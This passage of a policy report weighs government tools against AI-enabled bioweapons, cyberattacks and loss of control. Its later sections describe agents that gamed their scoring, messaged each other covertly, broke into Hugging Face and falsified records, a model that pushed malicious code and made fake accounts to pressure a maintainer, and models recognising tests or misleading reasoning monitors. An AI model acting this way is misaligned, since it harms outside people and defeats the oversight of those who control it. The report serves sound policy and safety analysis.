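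Congress already lets several financial regulators pay more than normal civil service rates, and it could do the same for AI evaluators. It could also charge developers a compulsory fee, as it does for nuclear plants. Unlike an auditor's client, a developer could not stop paying because it disliked the results. If five developers split a fee of $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

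Testers need far less computing power than developers because they only run models, not train them. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. Even so, thorough tests could cost more than CAISI can afford. If one good test needed 1,000 runs at $200 each, ten such tests on each of 20 models would cost $40 million, four times CAISI's reported budget. A law could require developers to supply computing power for tests of their own models, provided that evaluators controlled its use.

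### A state-run laboratory

A government could also build frontier AI itself. *Radical Optionality* discusses essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to eventually ban private work on transformative AI and run its own project, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory run by many countries, with a ban on similar work everywhere else.

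Current public projects and proposals are much more modest. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI in science. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that would help the Commerce Department with tasks such as standards and export controls.

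The case for a state laboratory follows partly from Hart and colleagues' model. Safety is hard to specify in a contract, and a laboratory without investors has less reason to cut it. Public managers also have less incentive to innovate, which is usually a drawback but could help if AI is advancing too fast. A single laboratory would not have to beat domestic rivals to market, and its researchers could share every safety discovery with all their colleagues.

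These benefits depend on closing or absorbing the private laboratories. Otherwise the state laboratory is one more competitor, backed by a government that wants it to win. A ban on private work is a mandate, and a government able to enforce that ban could also impose strict safety rules on private developers without running a laboratory.

Cost is a serious obstacle for the United States, but not a decisive one. NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending at the height of the Moon programme, and the same share today would be about $300 billion a year. That is less than the four largest technology investors spent in 2025, though only part of that went to training frontier models. Britain's £1.5 billion of public computing equipment equals about 0.5 percent of their spending, so Britain could test frontier models but could not, on its own, compete with their developers.

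A multinational laboratory would spread the cost and keep any one country from controlling the results. But international projects can be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor with 33 participating countries, was once scheduled to start operating in 2016 and is now scheduled to begin research in 2034. If AI capabilities keep doubling every few months while governments negotiate over staff and sites, the laboratory may open long after the danger it was meant to prevent has arrived.

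A national laboratory could move faster, but rivals might treat it as a weapons programme and speed up their own. It might also fail to protect its models from theft, as Soviet spies copied the American bomb design despite the secrecy around it. The laboratory would also concentrate power in the government that ran it. At a minimum, a separate body would need access to the laboratory's models and the legal power to stop its work. The US Atomic Energy Commission had no such supervisor, and a government racing its rivals would be reluctant to create one.

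## Which tools fit deliberate misuse?

Governments can try to stop the making of biological weapons at the point of sale, because these weapons require physical materials that only certain companies sell. An attack on a power grid's computers requires little more than an internet connection and a capable AI model, so governments have to stop this kind of misuse mostly by protecting the target.

### The steps to a biological attack

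An AI-assisted biological attack has about six steps. Somebody decides to attack, gets access to an AI model, uses it for guidance, acquires materials and releases a pathogen. Doctors and officials then respond.

People who want to cause mass harm have rarely had the skill to do it. Chin gives the example of the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to use it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to cause mass deaths with biological agents in the early 1990s and failed. The main worry about AI is that it could give such people the skill they lack.

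Police and intelligence agencies work on the first step, but a lone attacker may leave no signs for them to notice. Most other tools apply to later steps.

### How much AI helps novices

Two trials published in early 2026 reached different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt safe tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use AI models as well as the internet. Four people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five without it, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial cannot rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's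 chances or that it slightly reduced them.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests experts also took. About 90 percent of the novices with AI said they had little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

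The likely explanation is that AI models were already good at supplying knowledge but did much less to improve skill at the laboratory bench. That gap may have narrowed since. The laboratory trial used mid-2025 models, which are far weaker than those on sale in December 2026, so its result offers little reassurance now. But as long as the physical work remains hard, a government can still do a lot of good by controlling materials, even if it cannot control guidance.

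### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA online. A company that checks the buyer and compares each order against known pathogens and toxins can refuse to make something dangerous. DNA companies are a good chokepoint because there are few of them, they have business addresses, and officials can test them with decoy orders.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private efforts to prevent misuse began after researchers synthesized a poliovirus in 2002. Screening was voluntary, so a company that skipped it could undercut its competitors. A mandate would remove that advantage, and many DNA makers want one. Their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening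 and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

Large DNA makers may also hope that a mandate will shut out smaller rivals. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, respond that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. They also cite a British estimate that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, but screening is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if an attack isn't very likely.

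The United States does not yet have a general mandate. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy for anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must:

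- run every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through screening software that NIST has verified
- check who their customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

Until now the government has mostly let suppliers certify themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new rules take full effect in October 2027.

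In practice the policy is a spending tool, because it works through the threat of losing federal money. That threat is serious for a university, because a violation can bar the offender from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But it does not deter private buyers without federal grants, who probably include most terrorists.

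Experts see other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, although laboratories already own many older ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy back the older machines but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part.

Congress could close the largest gap by passing the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would direct the commerce secretary to write rules for DNA companies. The companies would have to screen both orders and customers, regardless of who pays for the order, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The House has a similar bill.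 Both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first, and NTI wants the next Congress to combine them.

Other governments are at an earlier stage. British ministers were considering a law in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). A European proposal includes screening and reporting duties, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. National ministers held only a first debate on it in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. An American mandate could affect other countries before these laws pass. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers.

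### Why partial screening can fail

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80 percent of providers to screen by 2030. Suppose exactly 80 percent do, and each of them catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker knows and how often the attacker can try:

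| Attacker's situation | Chance of getting the order |
|---|---|
| Picks a provider at random and tries once | 28% |
| Picks at random and can try three times | 63% |
| Knows which providers do not screen | 100% |

For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which providers might let an order through. The table also shows that reporting matters, because an attacker can't try again if the first flagged order leads to an arrest.

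AI may also make dangerous orders harder to recognise. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* points out that most screening compares an order with known threats, while AI can redesign a sequence and keep its harmful function. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that existing software missed many such redesigns. After its makers updated it, the software caught on average 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. A mandate should therefore require screening software to pass regular tests, as the new American policy does, rather than prescribe a fixed list of forbidden sequences.

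### Lessons from methamphetamine

Blocked buyers may also find another source. The best measurement of this comes from illegal drugs. In 1995 the US government shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the country's chemical ingredients for methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and related hospital admissions fell by half.

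The effect faded as producers found new suppliers. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. In the coverage model, displacement rose from near zero to near one.

Later laws restricted sales of cold medicines that contain an ingredient used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, found that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent but found no sign that people used less of the drug. Larger producers presumably replaced the lost supply.

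DNA screening should cause less displacement than drug control. Drug producers had paying customers, which gave other suppliers a reason to enter the market. A would-be bioterrorist doesn't offer suppliers steady business, and may give up after a refusal. But a drug policy that works for only a year still protects many people, whereas a single successful biological attack could kill millions. Screening is well worth having, but a government should expect some attackers to get past it.

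### Detection, stockpiles and clean air

Later defences work whether a pathogen came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. They are largely public goods, so they suit public spending and direct provision. For example, a city that detects an outbreak early also protects other cities.

Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means the response starts with one sixteenth as many cases.

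Britain is spending on several of these defences. *Project Andromeda* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that the government has committed £580 million to a biological defence laboratory and other improvements at its military research site at Porton Down. The government is also starting an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The lab has up to £300 million in backing, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), but only £100 million of that is public money. The rest is computing power, technical support and credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the £300 million figure overstates how many scientists the lab could hire.

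Public detection systems can also waste money. After the anthrax letters, the United States installed air samplers in more than 30 cities under the BioWatch programme. *Biosurveillance* (GAO, 2015) reports 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none caused by an attack. GAO also found that officials lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. Meanwhile, simpler work can go undone. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

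Stockpiles have a different weakness in that governments neglect them between emergencies. The US handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when covid-19 arrived. A long-term purchase contract, like the one for pneumococcal vaccines, makes such neglect less likely.

Clean indoor air may be the most neglected defence. Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs before anyone has identified them, so they can protect people in the first days of an outbreak. *Increasing Ventilation Reduces SARS-CoV-2 Airborne Transmission in Schools* (Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms. Students in rooms with mechanical ventilation were at least 74 percent less likely to catch covid-19. The study was not randomised, and schools with ventilation may have differed in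 other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. Building owners pay for cleaner air, but occupants and the people they might infect get most of the benefit, which is a good reason to subsidise ventilation in existing buildings. A building code may be cheaper for new ones.

### Why cyberattacks are different

In a cyberattack, an attacker gets access to a capable model, finds a weakness in a target's computers, breaks in and causes damage. The victim then tries to recover. As Chin points out, all of this can happen digitally, and in theory AI agents could do it without human help. The attacker doesn't need a physical shipment that an inspector could stop. Many attackers also live in countries that will not arrest them.

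A government also can't simply ban the dangerous skill. Curl and Rozenshtein stress that the abilities that help attackers also help defenders. A security engineer looks for flaws in a hospital's software in much the same way a criminal does, but then fixes them.

Attackers already use AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure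 around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Good practice may soon not be enough. On 1 December Britain's AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute hardened without deliberately leaving a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The models had some advantages, since nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, at $168 a run, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for less than the yearly cost of one skilled engineer.

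### Warnings and patches

A warning is the cheapest defence when a fix already exists. In 2023 the US agency CISA sent 1,754 warnings about vulnerable devices that ransomware gangs could exploit. By its count, owners fixed, protected or disconnected the device after 852 of the warnings, or 49 percent. Some would have done so anyway, but warnings cost so little that they are worth sending even if they prompt only a few owners to act.

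The other half shows the limits of warnings, as does the WannaCry attack of May 2017. *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (National Audit Office, 2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and the health service's technology agency had twice told trusts to install it. The agency had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

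Hospitals in this position need both a legal duty to meet a security standard and the money to meet it. Without the duty, they might spend the money on more visible needs. This combination covers most utilities and hospitals, because the government knows who they are and can inspect them. It does not protect the many small businesses that inspectors will never visit.

Defenders also have to fix flaws quickly. Bitsight, a company that rates computer security, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 621 days to fix others. If AI agents can turn a newly published flaw into an attack within hours, most organisations will be exposed for months. Automatic updates would help more than further warnings, and a government could require software companies to turn them on by default.

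### Vetted access and customer checks

Limits on access to AI models apply to both kinds of misuse. With vetted access, a developer offers its model's most dangerous abilities only to customers it has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos.

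Giving defenders access first is better than withholding a model from everyone, because they can find flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. But the company decides who counts as a defender. Large banks and software firms will probably qualify more easily than the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. A government could set the criteria and pay for the volunteers' access.

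Customer checks also need to continue after the sale, because the illegally resold access in the NCSC's report suggests that some attackers use accounts that other people opened. Cloud companies that rent out computing power could also check their customers. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the Biden administration pursued such checks under an order that the Trump administration has since repealed. These checks can catch a customer who rents thousands of chips, but an attacker who runs a small model on a few machines would hardly stand out.

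### Removing dangerous training data

Vetting does not work for open-weight models, and users can remove the models' safeguards. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of these models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of fairly small language models. The models kept their other abilities, and extensive further training did not fully restore the missing knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

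Filtering works less well against hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is more specialised, and few customers would miss it.

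### How long a restriction lasts

Limits on closed models protect the public only until open-weight models catch up. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that this takes six to seven months for hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models overall. The two figures measure different abilities, but Epoch's estimate came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap in hacking may have shrunk.

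If the gap is six or seven months, then by the middle of 2027 anyone may be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra. Even a complete American ban on releasing weights could not prevent this, because Raschka put the best American open-weight model about six months behind, and an attacker would use the better Chinese one. Moonshot's filtering suggests that Chinese developers may accept some limits, so an agreement with China could achieve more than an American ban. It would have to cover every capable developer.

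The restrictions still create a delay, as the closure of the two chemical suppliers did. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Six months is barely longer than the 174 days that organisations typically take to fix a flaw that attackers are already using. A government that restricts a model without speeding up repairs would mostly postpone the attacks.

For biology, the delay could give DNA screening time to take effect before open-weight models offer much better guidance. The timing is tight, because the American policy will not be fully in force until October 2027 and a law covering private buyers would take longer.

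The table sets out both chains. "Coverage" means who or what the tool reaches.

| Step | Best-suited tool | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological: intent | Police and intelligence work (direct provision) | Plotters who leave traces | Lone attackers may leave none |
| Biological: access to a model | Vetted access and customer checks (mandate) | Closed models | Open-weight models and resold accounts |
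| Biological: guidance | Removal of dangerous training data (mandate) | Models from developers who comply | Users can supply the missing information |
| Biological: materials | DNA-synthesis screening (mandate) | Federally funded American buyers from October 2027; all customers of American suppliers if Congress acts | Unscreened suppliers and older benchtop machines |
| Biological: release | Clean indoor air (spending, with building codes) | People in equipped buildings | Slow to install; no help against germs that spread in other ways |
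| Biological: response | Detection, stockpiles and vaccines (spending and direct provision) | Potentially everyone, whatever the source of the outbreak | Neglect between emergencies |
| Cyber: access to a model | Vetted access and customer checks (mandate) | Closed models | Open-weight models catch up within months |
| Cyber: finding a weakness | Early model access for defenders (spending) | Software that somebody maintains | Users install fixes slowly |
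| Cyber: break-in | Warnings, security standards and money to meet them (information, mandate and spending) | Hospitals, utilities and others that officials can identify | Small organisations without security staff |
| Cyber: damage and recovery | Backups and emergency teams (mandate and direct provision) | Essential services | Too few teams if many targets fail at once |

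## Which tools fit loss of control of AI systems?

Loss of control starts inside a few well-known companies, whereas attackers who misuse AI may be anonymous or abroad. A government trying to prevent loss of control can therefore easily find the people whose behaviour has to change, but telling whether the systems they build are safe is much harder.

### From training to failed correction

The path to loss of control has four steps. A developer trains a system that pursues aims nobody intended. Tests fail to detect the problem. The system then gains access to computers or money, or influence over people's decisions, often inside the company before release. Finally, people try and fail to correct it or shut it down.

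An AI system's unintended aim can be mundane. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. Training had in effect taught the agents to get a passing score by any means.

Several features of this pathway favour mandates. There are only about five frontier developers, governments can enforce laws against them, and they can afford large fines. Officials can check whether a company has installed a particular safeguard. Early failures usually do limited damage, which leaves time to learn from them. But a loss of control could be permanent, and even early failures can develop quickly. In one series of tests, OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on 8 July 2026 and were running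 code on another company's platform the next day.

A rule that a model must pass a safety test is limited by the quality of the test, and nobody can yet define in measurable terms what it means for a system to have the right aims.

### Tests that models recognise

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target. The researchers counted how often a model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains free software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

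A regulator using these exercises as a licensing test would reject Mythos 5 and approve Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

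Another reason GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret is that, in 89 percent of runs, the model stated that the results it received were fabricated. It might behave better on a real network, in which case the test overstates the danger.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose that one model in ten has dangerous aims, and that a test exposes 80 percent of the dangerous models that do not recognise it and none of those that do. Safe models always pass. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If they recognise it nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.3 percent.

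Asking a model whether an attack would harm real people does not reliably show whether it will attack. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed a real incident in simulation and added evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. In the most extreme version, Mythos 5's working notes included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

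Even a test that no model recognised would need many runs to rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 200 failures among 20,000 agents. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but it is half the reported annual budget of CAISI, the American testing body.

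Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that mandatory disclosure works when a company is hiding something outsiders could understand, but is less effective when a system can game its own evaluation. Rost bases this on one analyst's ratings of six cases and offers it as a hypothesis. The AISI results are consistent with it, and suggest that rules should depend less on how a model behaves in tests and more on what it could do if its aims were bad.

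### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

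The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
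| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | It did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | It began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

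A duty to report near misses could have helped. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access within 72 hours of noticing it, officials would have learned of it about five weeks before the attack. Preparing the report might also have brought the problem to senior managers' attention. California's law generally requires a report of a loss of control only if somebody is hurt.

A rule that requires developers to report incidents should also require them to search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for similar break-ins and found three. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

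Requiring a licence to release a model would have changed nothing, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, which was for internal research. A licence for internal use could have helped if it had set conditions on containment. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not run these tests with the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own estimates, made after it studied the attack, so they may be too favourable. But an inspector would not need to know a model's aims to check whether monitoring is running.

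Liability would have given OpenAI another reason to investigate the early warnings, and OpenAI could have paid for the damage. But it already had a strong reason to protect its own systems, and the agents broke into those too. Its staff seem mainly to have misjudged what they saw. Liability also depends on knowing whom to sue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A developer that expected to pay heavy damages might have kept quiet, which is another reason to require reporting. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

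An on-site government evaluator could have questioned the 27 June decision without worrying about OpenAI's research schedule. The evaluator would have needed the power to stop the test, since OpenAI's staff had seen the alert and decided to continue.

Afterwards, OpenAI invited in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, excluded its planned repairs from their scope, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI was very forthcoming and removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. But it also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A board like the NTSB could investigate without a company's invitation.

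### When a government test went wrong

Later that month, AISI caused an incident of its own when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

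A licence based on alignment tests might not have prevented this. Before the incident, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than nearly all its other earlier models. In the same assessment, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. A careful regulator might therefore have approved it only for use in secure test environments, but to prevent the incident, that condition would also have had to apply to AISI.

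Public warnings did not prevent the incident either. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the incident at AISI began on 25 July. A more specific alert, about impossible tasks and internet access, might have helped other testers see what to fix, because the two incidents had a cause in common. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up its tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution. At OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from a group that none of its models had ever solved.

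Liability would have added little, since there was no known damage to pay for. If there had been, a court would have had to divide the blame between Anthropic, which trained the model, and AISI, which ran the test.

Government evaluators were in charge in this case, so their presence alone was not a safeguard. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team discovered the problem on 28 July when it noticed unusual data transfers. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests. Any law that places evaluators inside companies should hold the evaluators to the same containment rules as the developers.

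### Why release is too late

A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. During that time, the model may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of the next model. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal use.

A single check before internal use is not enough either. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For example, a licence could first allow 50 employees to use a model without internet access, then allow wider use after a month without serious incidents.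 This would slow the company's research, so regulators would need to decide quickly.

Voluntary testing cannot guarantee that a model is even checked before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release and found more unauthorised attack activity than in earlier OpenAI models (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But AISI could not order OpenAI to fix the problem before releasing the model.

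### Measuring automated AI research

Internal use matters most when AI systems help build their successors. A system with unintended aims could leave a flaw in code that nobody checks carefully, without having to break into anything.

The AI Security Institute looked for such sabotage and found no model that started it unprompted. When researchers gave models work in which sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. After an earlier round of tests, the institute warned that its method might miss a model that sabotages research only when confident of success.

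A rule on automated research would need a measure of how much of the work AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The October figure ranged from 25 percent for writing code that serves models to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

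These figures would make a poor legal limit. They cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so a company could lower its success rate by giving agents harder ones. They also do not show how much faster research is going. If agents do a share a of the work s times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If agents work ten times as fast as people and do half the work, research goes 1.8 times as fast. If they do 90 percent, it goes 5.3 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 9.2 times. This calculation ignores other limits, such as the computing power needed for experiments. Still, it shows that research may speed up only modestly until people do very little of the work, so a regulator that waited for a dramatic acceleration could act too late.

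Spending is easier to check. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. But that figure doesn't show whether people understand what the agents are doing. Evaluators could test this by planting known flaws in AI-written code and counting how many the human reviewers catch. The pacing powers in the SAFE AI Act draft would need measures like these.

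Tests of whether AI can replace researchers can also become too easy. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, quotes Anthropic's admission that its tests no longer showed that Mythos Preview fell short of the relevant threshold. The company relied instead on its staff's judgment, from experience, that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. That judgment may well have been right, but a regulator would have had trouble checking it.

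### Research, safety cases or a slower pace

Some people want governments to fund research before they write rules. They argue that a law passed now could require tests that models already recognise, and that companies would then work on passing those tests. Research grants, such as Britain's £27 million Alignment Project, avoid that mistake. This argument is good against certifying a model's aims but weak against containment rules, because OpenAI already had monitoring tools and did not run them on the tests that led to the attack.

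Another position is that developers should have to produce safety cases now. Anthropic's April 2026 Alignment Risk Update resembles one, with sections on the threat, the specific pathways and the evidence. A mandatory safety case for OpenAI's tests would probably have relied on the assumption that agents could not reach the internet. If the law had also suspended permission whenever a key assumption failed, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May.

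A regulator might still accept a bad safety case. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in software connected to it. Monitoring can also fail. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model's false justifications can mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. A safety case therefore needs to rely on several independent barriers, and the developer should have to renew the case as its models become more capable.

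Supporters of a slower pace doubt that barriers can keep up with more capable models. In AISI's exercises, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle. Models that hold back for that reason may attack more often as they become more capable. The share of runs in which OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

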